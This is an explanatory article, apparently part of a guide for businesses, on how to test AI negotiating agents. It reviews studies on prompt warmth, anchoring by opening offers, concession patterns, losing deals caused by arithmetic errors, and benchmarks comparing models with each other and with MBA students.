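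The agents' results differed much more than the randomness in a model's output would explain, which suggests that agents do not simply pursue the goal they are given. *Agentic Interactions* reports that results varied, if anything, more between agents than between people bargaining for themselves. The characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 16.9% of the variation. The text of the prompts, converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, explained 63%. Such lists are long enough to fit some chance patterns, so the 63% may overstate the influence of the wording.

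The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, but those people's gender and personality still helped to predict how well the agents did. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those seen when people bargain directly, so a good negotiator is not necessarily good at briefing an agent. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue your goal "machine fluency", and expect it to become a new source of inequality. They also warn of "specification hazard", which arises because nobody can fully see what objective an agent is pursuing when its instructions are incomplete.

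If a firm uses one standard mandate, the habits of the employee who wrote it affect every negotiation. Choosing that employee by personality would be a mistake, because personal characteristics left more than 80% of the variation unexplained. A more useful precaution is to have two or three people separately write mandates for the same purchase, then test each mandate against the same set of counterparts.

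### Whether it pays to be warm or tough

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, provide the largest body of evidence on negotiating style. In the MIT contest they ran, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which held over 180,000 negotiations. The participants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the final round, their agents negotiated a chair sale, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale was only about price, but the other two covered several issues, so trades between issues could benefit both sides.

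OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored every prompt for warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs), each from 0 to 100. A prompt could score high on both.

| | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Apparently less often |
| Agent's own result, counting failed talks | Better on price and in contracts | Better on price |
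| Agent's own result when there was a deal | Worse in contracts | Better on price and in contracts |
| Joint gain in contracts, counting failed talks | Higher | No significant difference |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No significant difference |

Warm agents came out ahead because their talks broke down less often, although they tended to get worse terms when they reached a deal. In an invented example with the bicycle, a cold agent buys at $50 and gains $20 per deal. If it reaches a deal in 60% of its attempts, it gains $12 per attempt on average. A warm agent pays $53 and gains only $17 per deal, but if it reaches a deal in 80% of its attempts, it averages $13.60 per attempt.

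The evidence against dominance is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues describe dominant agents as more prone to deadlock, and these agents did have longer negotiations, which were more likely to end without agreement. But they also report that dominance significantly affected only how much value an agent claimed for itself. Warmth did not change this effect. Dominant agents got better terms whether they were warm or cold, which suggests that an agent can be pleasant and still press hard on price. PYMNTS describes an entry called "Therapist 2.0" that first built rapport, then used what it had learned to claim value. It did well at reaching deals, creating joint gains and satisfying its counterparts.

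Adding "be warm" to a mandate may not produce these gains. Participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and the main analysis compared prompts only by warmth and dominance. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The satisfaction scores came from the agents themselves. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.576, meaning the two shared about a third of their variation, so a human supplier might react differently. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it coldly.

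The prompt that won the contest overall had the agent prepare by working out its priorities, the worth of each item, its acceptable prices and walk-away point, what the counterpart probably wanted, and which strategy suited the situation. The agent thus wrote much of its own mandate. An earlier draft of the MIT paper, covering about 120,000 negotiations, reports that this agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain and the 93rd for value claimed. We can't tell from one successful prompt which parts helped, but this preparation is easy to try.

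### Why instructions mattered in some markets and hardly at all in others

Anthropic, by contrast, found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did when it re-ran every trading floor from Project Swap dozens of times, after the live trading, with different models and instructions. Anthropic sells models, so this finding suits it, but its earlier experiment, Project Deal, had a similar result. Harsher instructions there had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, according to ForkLog.

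Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers varied. The MIT contest ran on a single model, so prompts will account for more of the variation between entries than they would in a market where the models differ too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Imas and colleagues also looked at better models and report, without figures, "not much of a difference". A single car with a single price may give a stronger model little to exploit.

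"Instructions" also meant different things in different studies. Prompt writers for the Camry and for the MIT contest could set an agent's whole strategy, including its opening offer, its concessions and when to walk away. The harsher instructions in Project Deal changed the agent's manner, and an agent that haggles rudely but has the same limits and facts may well reach the same price. Information about the principal is a third kind of input, and Project Swap is evidence that it matters a great deal, even though changes to the instructions mattered less than the choice of model.

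Warmth may have helped agents at MIT because an agent that fell out with its counterpart got no deal from that negotiation. Warm agents gained mainly by avoiding this outcome. On an open trading floor, an agent that puts off one counterpart can approach another, so warmth matters less. If this is right, tone deserves more attention when a firm has only one possible supplier than when a buyer can choose among dozens of second-hand bicycles.

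Anthropic's re-runs are better evidence of cause and effect because the company changed the instructions itself, while the MIT researchers compared prompts that people had chosen to write. But re-runs cover only the instructions that someone thought to try. A firm can find out whether the mandate or the model matters more for its own purchases with a small experiment that runs two models, with two mandates each, against the same counterparts. If the results differ more between mandates than between models, the firm should improve the mandate before paying for a stronger model.

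## Testing whether opening offers and irrelevant numbers sway the agent

A buyer's agent can have careful instructions and still overpay because the seller named a high price first. This effect is hard to diagnose because an opening offer can also be useful evidence of the seller's lowest price. Suppose people selling used bicycles usually ask for $20 more than the least they would accept. A buyer who hears $60 can then guess that the seller would take $40, and one who hears $80 can guess $60. An agent that offered more after hearing $80 than after hearing $60 would therefore be reasoning correctly.

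### Why a strong correlation proves little

Much of the research on anchoring between language models builds on NegotiationArena, a free testing platform that Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* It has three games. In the first, a buyer and a seller haggle over one object. In the second, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if they never agree. In the third, the players swap two kinds of resource.

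To look for anchoring, Bianchi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play both sides of 100 sales, with the seller's limit drawn at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80. Opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that a higher opening price always went with a higher final price. GPT-4 also tended to split the difference between the last two offers. A seller can easily exploit this habit by asking for more. A buyer that splits the difference after offering $40 will go to $50 if the seller is asking $60, but to $70 if the seller is asking $100.

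Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the three games with six newer models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They measured anchoring in the sales game, with Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro each bargaining against a copy of itself. The correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring.

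Their correlations can't establish this. The sellers chose their own openings, knowing their own limits, so a high opening often came from a seller who needed a high price. The scale can also create a correlation by itself. Ríos and colleagues expressed both prices as positions between the two limits, with 0 at the seller's limit and 1 at the buyer's. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and settles at 45. When the limits are 20 and 60, the opening is 0.75 on this scale and the final price is 0.63. When the limits are 40 and 80, they are 0.25 and 0.13. Over the range of limits in the study, this seller would produce a correlation above 0.9, although its opening never changed and so could not have influenced anything.

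That seller is plausible, because the study also found that sellers with many different limits opened at one of a few stock prices, either 50 or another multiple of five. This is better evidence of a fault than the correlations are. Every buyer was willing to pay at least 60, so a seller that opened at 50 had given up at least 10 before bargaining began. Anyone can check a selling agent for the same habit by running it with twenty different limits and listing its opening prices.

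### A test with a random opening ask

A better test for anchoring fixes both sides' limits and picks the seller's opening price at random, so that the price carries no information about the seller. In the bicycle example, the buyer's agent has its usual limit of $70, and a simple program plays the seller with a limit of $40. The program opens at either $60 or $100 in each run. It then names no more prices, rejects the agent's first two offers, and accepts the third if it is at least $40. Because the seller behaves the same way after either opening, any difference in the final price must come from the agent.

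Here are some invented results from 200 runs:

| | Opening ask of $60 | Opening ask of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Deals | 95 | 80 |
| Mean price when there was a deal | $52 | $61 |
| Mean gain per run, counting failed talks as zero | $17.10 | $7.20 |

The ask rose by $40 and the mean price by $9, so each extra dollar asked added about 23 cents to the price. If individual prices typically vary by about $8 around their mean, the plausible range for this figure is roughly 17 to 28 cents, clearly above zero. With only five deals per ask, the range would include zero.

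Failed talks matter as much as agreed prices, because an average price leaves out the deals that fell through, and these may differ from the rest. In a bargaining experiment on startup funding, *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) found that a more aggressive opening led to better terms when there was an agreement but made agreement less likely. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) warns of this problem in its own results. Its buyers opened at almost the same price in English and Korean, yet the average agreed price, on a standardised scale, was 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean. The language affected which negotiations ended in agreement, so the gap does not show that Korean gets buyers a better price. Similar openings can also lead to very different concessions.

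The price may rise with the ask because the agent doesn't know that the ask was random and treats $100 as evidence that the bicycle is expensive. To check this, the tester can run the negotiations again and tell the agent that a lottery chose the opening ask. If the 23 cents shrinks to nearly zero, the agent was making a reasonable inference from the number. If the effect remains, the agent is anchoring. Either way, a seller who discovers the pattern can make money by opening higher, so the first round measures how exploitable the agent is and the second helps to explain why.

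In ordinary haggling, the seller's later asking prices also depend on its opening price, which can add to the effect. A buyer's agent may avoid some of this by making the first offer. In camera sales negotiated between models, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

A firm that wants a more realistic scripted counterpart can borrow the design of *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The program draws its limit, urgency and manner at random and hides all three from the agent, so the same limit can come with a mild opening or a harsh one. The evaluator sees everything the agent doesn't, and can tell whether a poor result came from the agent or from a difficult counterpart. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents on the same 1,800 negotiations.

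### Numbers that have nothing to do with the price

Irrelevant numbers, such as a serial number or the price of an unrelated item, are easier to test because they shouldn't change the agent's valuation at all.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, sets out a design that tests for irrelevant numbers and useful ones together. The model estimates a quantity after seeing a number that is either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. In some runs, the prompt presents the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. In others, the same number comes from "a reliable reference source". An index measures the pull:

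index = ln(estimate after high number ÷ estimate after low number) ÷ ln(high number ÷ low number)

An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved in full proportion to it. For example, a bicycle might be worth $50, with $75 as the high number and $33.33 as the low one. If the numbers are random, a hypothetical agent values the bicycle at $54 after seeing the high one and $50 after the low one, for an index of 0.09. If the same numbers come from a bicycle dealer, its valuations are $62 and $42, for an index of 0.48. This agent is slightly anchored by random numbers, but it distinguishes well between noise and evidence. The test includes the dealer's figures because an agent that ignored everything it read would otherwise get a perfect score.

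Recent research leaves little doubt that irrelevant numbers can affect models. Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six open-weight models in *Anchors in the Machine* and found that such numbers mostly made answers closer to them more probable, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. Kraishan (2026) tested seven models for six well-known human biases in management scenarios in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the same direction as in people.

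A model's confidence also affects how easily anchors sway it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models that were confidently wrong resisted anchors, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when their answers were accurate. A test should therefore use goods like those the agent will buy, because an agent that resists anchors on a new phone with a well-known price may still be easy to sway on a used bicycle.

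### Sellers who are told to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to an experiment than studies that only correlate prices. They took 161 items from real Craigslist listings, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. In one condition, the seller's agent had no special instructions. In another, its prompt told it to start above its target price to anchor the buyer. In a third, the prompt also warned the buyer of this tactic. Each condition covered 322 negotiations.

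The table converts their scores into the average price increase over the first condition, as a percentage of the gap between the two targets. If an item's targets are $100 and $200, 27% means the buyer paid $27 more on average.

| Buyer's model | Seller told to open high | Seller told to open high and buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
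| QwQ (reasoning model built on Qwen2.5) | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 44% | 31% |

The instruction clearly worked, but it may have changed more than the opening offer. In an apartment example from Takenami and colleagues, the seller without the instruction opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150, while the seller with it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, which the buyer's anchoring alone could hardly explain. The instructed seller probably also held out for longer, so the table measures the effect of the seller's whole strategy.

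GPT-4o buyers facing a high opening offer paid more on average, but they reported higher satisfaction in 32 of the 50 pairs of negotiations that the researchers read closely. The higher ratings apparently reflected the large discount from an inflated price. Asking an agent whether it got a good deal therefore can't replace checking the price.

Takenami and colleagues also gave the agents random personalities, using adjectives for five standard traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. None of the traits correlated significantly with how far the seller's tactic moved the buyer, so telling an agent to be disagreeable or conscientious is unlikely to protect it.

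### How offers move after the opening

An agent can also lose money through the way it concedes. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, describe each side's offers with a curve:

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the round, y is the offer, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The middle of the curve is d, and b is half the distance the negotiator is prepared to move. The parameter a sets the pace of concession and is negative for a seller whose offers fall. The parameter c shifts the curve in time, so the fastest concession comes at round c/a.

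Suppose a bicycle buyer has d = 50, b = 10, a = 1 and c = 3. Its first five offers are about $40, $42, $50, $58 and $60. The buyer holds firm, moves quickly around the third round, then holds firm again. At its fastest, it concedes a × b, or $10 a round. Shah and colleagues rescale this speed and call it "burstiness". The fast stretch lasts about 1.32/a rounds, and their rigidity index is the share of the negotiation outside it. For five rounds, that is 1 − 1.32/5, or 0.74. A value near 0 means the negotiator conceded steadily throughout.

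Shah and colleagues applied the curve to an earlier study's data on people negotiating over a house, and to 100 negotiations by each of four small OpenAI models. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000.

| | People | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median price | $230,000 | $225,000 | $228,500 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Middle of the buyer's curve | $230,500 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
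| Buyer's rigidity | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Seller's rigidity | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

People settled halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits, while the models settled nearer the seller's. In six further scenarios, Shah and colleagues changed how urgently each side needed a deal and what alternatives it had. These changes should have affected the price, but when the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4o mini's median was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1 nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000.

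The comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The buyer prompts printed for the unequal scenarios give a target of $225,000, which is also the seller's limit, so a buyer that kept returning to this figure may simply have been following its instructions. Negotiations also lasted only five or six turns on average, and a four-parameter curve can fit almost any sequence that short. The curve is more useful for longer negotiations. For short ones, a plot of the raw offers shows the same habits more simply.

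### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator avoids being swayed by the first number by thinking about what each term is worth to both sides. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether agents do this. A buyer and a seller, both Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. The researchers set each side's priorities at random. In some conditions, they gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted, with advice on using it as leverage.

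The agents understood the lists and, in their written reasoning, identified the counterpart's priorities early and mostly correctly, but they didn't benefit from the knowledge. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, informing only the seller raised the buyer's result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Sellers used the information to please buyers and asked for little in return. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern when the seller was informed, though the seller lost less.

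Cosentino and colleagues then compared the final price in 123 sales of one type of car with how much each side cared about price and with the first price either side proposed. The final price was only weakly related to the agents' priorities but strongly related to the first proposal, which the researchers interpreted as anchoring. The agents chose their own first proposals, so the same doubt applies here as to the correlations in NegotiationArena. The weak relationship with priorities is still worrying, because an agent that cares a great deal about price should usually get a better one, perhaps by giving way on colour or delivery.

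### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Longer reasoning** has mixed results. In Takenami and colleagues' negotiations, QwQ resisted a high opening offer better than the model it was built on, but o1 did no better than GPT-4o until its prompt included a warning about the tactic. Kraishan varied how much four reasoning models could think before answering, and found that more thinking did not reliably reduce bias. However, the models made single judgements rather than negotiating, and some used little of the thinking they were allowed. The results may differ because reasoning helps an agent keep haggling towards its target but does less to stop a number from shifting its judgement.

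Warnings and instructions help somewhat. The warning in Takenami and colleagues' experiment reduced the damage for all six models but removed it only for QwQ. Telling a model to ignore a number may help less. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) told a GPT-4 agent playing a landlord not to "anchor on middle options without strategic justification" and checked pilot transcripts for unprompted compromise. They didn't test the prompt without that instruction, so the study doesn't show whether it helped. The instruction also targeted the pull of middle options rather than that of a counterpart's opening offer.

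**Restating the numbers** is easy and promising. Kraishan added one line telling models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering, and anchoring fell on all five test questions. With so few questions, a result this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time, and the method has not yet been tried in a negotiation.

**Setting a target before seeing an offer** is common advice for people, but these experiments don't test whether it protects agents. All the buyers in Takenami and colleagues' study had a target price from the start, and high opening offers still cost them money. So a target in the mandate isn't enough protection, though buyers without one might have done even worse. A stricter version would have the agent write down a valuation and its first three offers before the software shows it the seller's ask. This is only a proposal, but a developer could evaluate it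 in an afternoon with the random-ask test.

**Stating each trade explicitly** did not help when Cosentino and colleagues tested it. Before every offer, both agents had to name something to give up, something to demand in return and the resulting package. Among informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by adding accessories and cutting the allowance back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's undid part of the trade the buyer had proposed. DeepSeek-R1 did not clearly benefit either.

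A firm can also change the negotiation rules, for example by separating binding offers from talk. It should repeat the random-ask test with and without whichever remedy it chooses. A prompt that cuts the pull from 23 cents to 10 isn't worth using if it also makes the agent walk away from half of the deals it should accept.

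## Testing for losing, slow and over-generous deals

Walking away too often is a fault, but a high agreement rate doesn't prove that an agent bargains well, because an agent that accepts every offer has an agreement rate of 100%.

In an invented example, two agents each try to buy a bicycle 100 times, with the usual limit of $70. In 80 of each agent's negotiations, the seller would accept $40. In the other 20, the seller needs at least $80, so there should be no sale. The agreeable agent always buys in the first round, paying $65 to the sellers who would accept $40 and $85 to those who need at least $80. The careful agent buys from none of the 20 sellers who need at least $80 and from 76 of the other 80, paying $52 in the third round.

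| Measure | Formula | Agreeable agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Deals ÷ negotiations | 100% | 76% |
| Losing-deal rate | Deals that leave the principal worse off ÷ deals | 20% | 0% |
| Share of possible surplus realised | Sum of both sides' gains ÷ sum of available surplus | 92% | 95% |
| Principal's share | Sum of the principal's gains ÷ sum of available surplus | 4% | 57% |
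| Surplus after delay | Sum of (both sides' gains × 0.9^(round − 1)) ÷ sum of available surplus | 92% | 77% |

The formula for surplus realised follows *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024). When no sale should happen, the available surplus is zero and any sale counts against the total. Each of the agreeable agent's 20 bad purchases therefore subtracts $10, the difference between the buyer's and seller's limits. The agent still realises 92% of the surplus, because overpaying mostly moves money from the buyer to the seller. It would look like a decent negotiator to anyone who checked only agreement and total surplus.

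The agreement rate is much more useful when the tester calculates it separately for negotiations that should end in a deal and negotiations that should fail. The careful agent agrees in 95% of the first group and none of the second, while the agreeable agent agrees in 100% of both. The test therefore needs to include some negotiations that should fail.

The tester should calculate surplus after delay using the principal's real cost of waiting, because that cost can change which deal is better. At the rate used earlier, with each extra round keeping 90% of the value, a deal in round three keeps $24.30 of the $30 surplus. The careful agent's $18 gain for its principal shrinks to $14.58, slightly less than the $15 gain from paying $55 in the first round. If waiting costs nothing, holding out for $52 was the right choice.

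### Nine models against a theoretical benchmark

Liang and Xu applied measures like these to nine models. In their game, a manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer resells it for $60. They negotiate one contract for a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both agents have instructions not to accept a loss.

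The benchmark is an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, given what it has learned from the offers so far. When the retailer opens, it orders a quantity that reveals its demand. A low-demand retailer orders slightly less than would suit it, so that a high-demand retailer has nothing to gain by imitating it. The manufacturer accepts at once. When the manufacturer opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand retailer will accept. A low-demand retailer refuses and makes a counter-offer, which the manufacturer accepts in round two. Negotiations that the manufacturer opens take 1.5 rounds on average, and the average across all negotiations is 1.25.

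The main experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations, each between two copies of the same model. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of them and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three tiers by capability.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Surplus realised | Surplus after delay | Losing deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
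| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |

Part of the delay came from the manufacturers' opening offers. These averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, so they suited neither kind of retailer well. The equilibrium offer would have separated the two kinds immediately.

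The strongest models reached better contracts but took the most rounds. Whether the better contract is worth the extra time depends on how much the deal loses value with delay. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the surplus before accounting for delay but only 50.8% after, the worst result of the nine models. A firm whose agents settle everything in a minute can mostly ignore the second figure. It matters more where each offer has to wait for a manager or a supplier's stock system.

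### Losing deals and bad arithmetic

A losing deal is a contract in which either side could expect to lose money. Two models made most of these deals. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was involved in losing deals 36.2% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B 20.0% of the time. Neither reasons at length before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in the same tier that does reason at length, had a rate of 2.9%. The two worst models were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

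In the transcripts that Liang and Xu quote, these deals look more like the result of arithmetic errors than of eagerness to agree. One retailer offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this would leave a small profit, when it could expect to resell them for about $2,161. A manufacturer offered 45 units for $900 and claimed that the price covered its costs, which were $1,350. Both agents were trying to make money and had instructions not to accept a loss, but neither checked its calculation.

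Losing deals accounted for only 12% of the surplus that the models failed to realise, less than failed talks or badly chosen quantities. Total surplus barely reflects one side's loss, as in the example of the agreeable bicycle buyer.

Liang and Xu conclude that instructions in the prompt are enough protection for the two upper tiers. That seems too optimistic. The strongest tier made no losing deals in 720, but a true rate of 0.4% would still produce that result about 6% of the time. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 contracts would sign about 40 losing ones. When the strongest models from different providers bargained with each other, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. An acceptance check takes so little effort that it seems worth keeping whatever the model.

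### Which side gains, and how much patience explains

The share of the surplus a model gets against a copy of itself is a poor guide to what a firm will get by using that model as its agent. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took 91% of the surplus from a copy of itself, but only 59% from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 61% from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Much of its success against its copy came from facing a weak seller. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other two models, it kept only 27% of the surplus.

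Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite profile. It split the surplus almost evenly when negotiating with itself, but against the other two models it took 67% of it as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Swapping the buyer and seller roles in any pair of these models changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. A firm therefore has to test its agent against other companies' models, in the role the agent will play.

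Patience also had a large effect. The prompts stated how much of its gain each side would keep after each extra round. When the buyer kept 90% and the seller 40%, buyers took 71% of the surplus. When the figures were reversed, buyers took 40%. The buyer's equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%, so the models responded in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the models divided the surplus. But the four features of the experiment covered by the calculation together explained only about 15% of the variation, so patience explained about 14% of the total. The model's provider wasn't one of the four features.

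Both agents' prompts stated both sides' patience, so part of the effect may have come from what the counterpart was told. A real buyer writes only its own agent's prompt and can't make a supplier's agent believe that the buyer's agent is patient. Liang and Xu acknowledge that they didn't test undisclosed patience.

In tests that held the counterpart's patience at 90%, the best patience figure for a principal to give the model varied. For sellers whose gains really kept 90% of their value each round, the truthful figure gave the best average result with all nine models. For buyers in the same position, five of the nine models did better with a figure that understated the buyer's patience. When gains lost value faster, most sellers did better by overstating their patience. These results don't support a general rule, so a principal who wants to use patience as a setting should try two or three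 values with the model they plan to use.

### What scripted counterparts reveal

Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench tests every agent against the same scripted counterpart and measures the share of the available surplus that the agent wins, counting failed talks as zero. This score equals the agent's agreement rate in negotiations where a deal is possible, multiplied by its average share in the deals it makes.

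A model that agrees more often can still win less of the surplus. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9% of the negotiations where a deal was possible but won only 52% of the surplus. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 agreed in 95.1% and won 72.1% of the surplus when it did, which gives 69% overall (0.951 × 0.721). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also won 69%, with an agreement rate of 99.3%. A ranking by agreement rate alone would have put Doubao first and GLM second from last.

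Zhang and colleagues also ran some simple programs as a comparison. One of them gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It also agreed in 99.9% of the possible deals, and it won 39% of the surplus, so a near-perfect agreement rate doesn't require negotiating skill. GPT-4o-mini, included as an older reference point, agreed in only 52% of the possible deals and won 19% of the surplus, less than any of the simple programs.

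The scripted counterpart also let Zhang and colleagues test whether friendly or threatening language influences an agent. They paired versions of the program whose messages revealed their attitude with versions whose messages revealed little. The messages never altered the program's prices or decisions. Revealing messages contain extra information, which should help a good negotiator, yet all 13 models won less when they received them, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Four of the 13 losses are individually small enough to be chance, but their shared direction is hard to dismiss.

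Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents concede too much when the other side is warm and cope badly when it applies pressure. The result is better evidence of over-eagerness than a high agreement rate, because nothing about the deal justified the extra concessions. The loss shrank for all eleven models they retested on real Amazon products, where the prompt included a reference price. Giving an agent a market price is therefore a sensible precaution, as long as the figure comes from the principal and not the seller.

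Better information about the counterpart helped little. In one condition, the agent received the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and manner, calculated from its offers so far. This closed 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's play and the best possible play. The car buyers and sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study also had trouble using what they knew to get better terms.

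In another version of the test, which measured results in dollars, the agent played a merchant and had to work out its profit from the resale value, the costs and the number of units. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best of the simple programs. Opus still missed 29% of the possible profit.

GPT-4o-mini left 80% unclaimed. It walked away from 66% of the scenarios, yet about a third of the deals it did close lost money, so an agent can evidently be too reluctant to deal and still make losing deals. In the price-only version, where its limit was a single number, the same model never agreed to an impossible deal, which again suggests that the problem was the arithmetic.

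### Agents against trained business students

But there is some good evidence that agents can bargain as well as trained people. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiated with students who were finishing an MBA negotiation course at a leading American university.

The first exercise was the sale of a small property, with only the price to settle. In the 68 sessions of the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. But the student was always the seller and GPT-5 always the buyer, and one role may simply have been easier. The study gives an idea of how much this can matter. In another price-only scenario, which models played against each other, Zhu and colleagues estimated each side's expected share as

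share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

where x adds up the difference in skill, the effect of speaking first and the advantage of the role. The role was worth about 0.47, so two equally skilled models would split the surplus roughly 62 to 38. That was a different scenario, and the property sale may have been fairer. Still, the experiment can't show how much of GPT-5's lead came from skill.

In the second exercise, students played both roles in negotiating a job offer with several terms. They had just received coaching for this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had extra software that kept private notes on the offers and planned each move. The students took 53.8% of the surplus, but with 40 negotiations, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Overall, GPT-5 beat the students on price, although the doubt about roles remains, and roughly matched them on a deal with several terms.

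A third comparison measured how much surplus two parties created together, again in a job negotiation. The 23 student pairs averaged 87.4% of the maximum. Pairs of GPT-5 agents realised 96.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%.

No model that used the note-keeping and planning software did significantly worse than the students, but this comparison includes only negotiations that ended in a verified deal. With the software, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 75.4% to 86.0% of the maximum, while its verified deals fell from 20 out of 20 to 12. If the missing deals are counted as zero, its result fell from 75% to 52%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved either way, from 76% to 90% with missing deals counted as zero. In some of the missing deals, the agents may have agreed but written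 down different terms, which would still leave a principal without a usable contract.

### How good averages and specific failures fit together

The difference between GPT-5's results and GPT-4o-mini's losing deals is easy to explain, because the models are from different generations. It is harder to explain why a single model, such as xAI's Grok 3, does well on average and still makes bad mistakes. With the planning software, Grok 3 ranked first of 13 models in PieArena's negotiations over several terms, narrowly ahead of GPT-5, but about 6% of its deals there left it worse off than no deal.

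Grok 3 also worked out the value of its deals correctly only 15% of the time. Across the 13 models without the software, the four with the worst arithmetic were the same four that made losing deals more than 1% of the time. But among deals that benefited both sides, Zhu and colleagues found no sign that models with better arithmetic won a larger share. A negotiator can apparently get a good price by pressing hard and conceding slowly, without knowing the contract's exact value, but it needs the arithmetic to recognise the few contracts it should refuse. Because those contracts are rare, they barely affect a ranking by average share, even though a company would have to honour them.

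Arithmetic is also where models have improved most. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued its deals correctly 5.4% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 99.6% of the time. For xAI's models, the rate rose from 15.3% with Grok 3 to 93.5% with Grok 4. As valuation errors became rarer, so did losing deals. The added software sometimes made losing deals more common, as with GPT-4.1, whose rate rose from 2.2% to 7.0%, perhaps because the notes and plans gave the model more text to keep track of.

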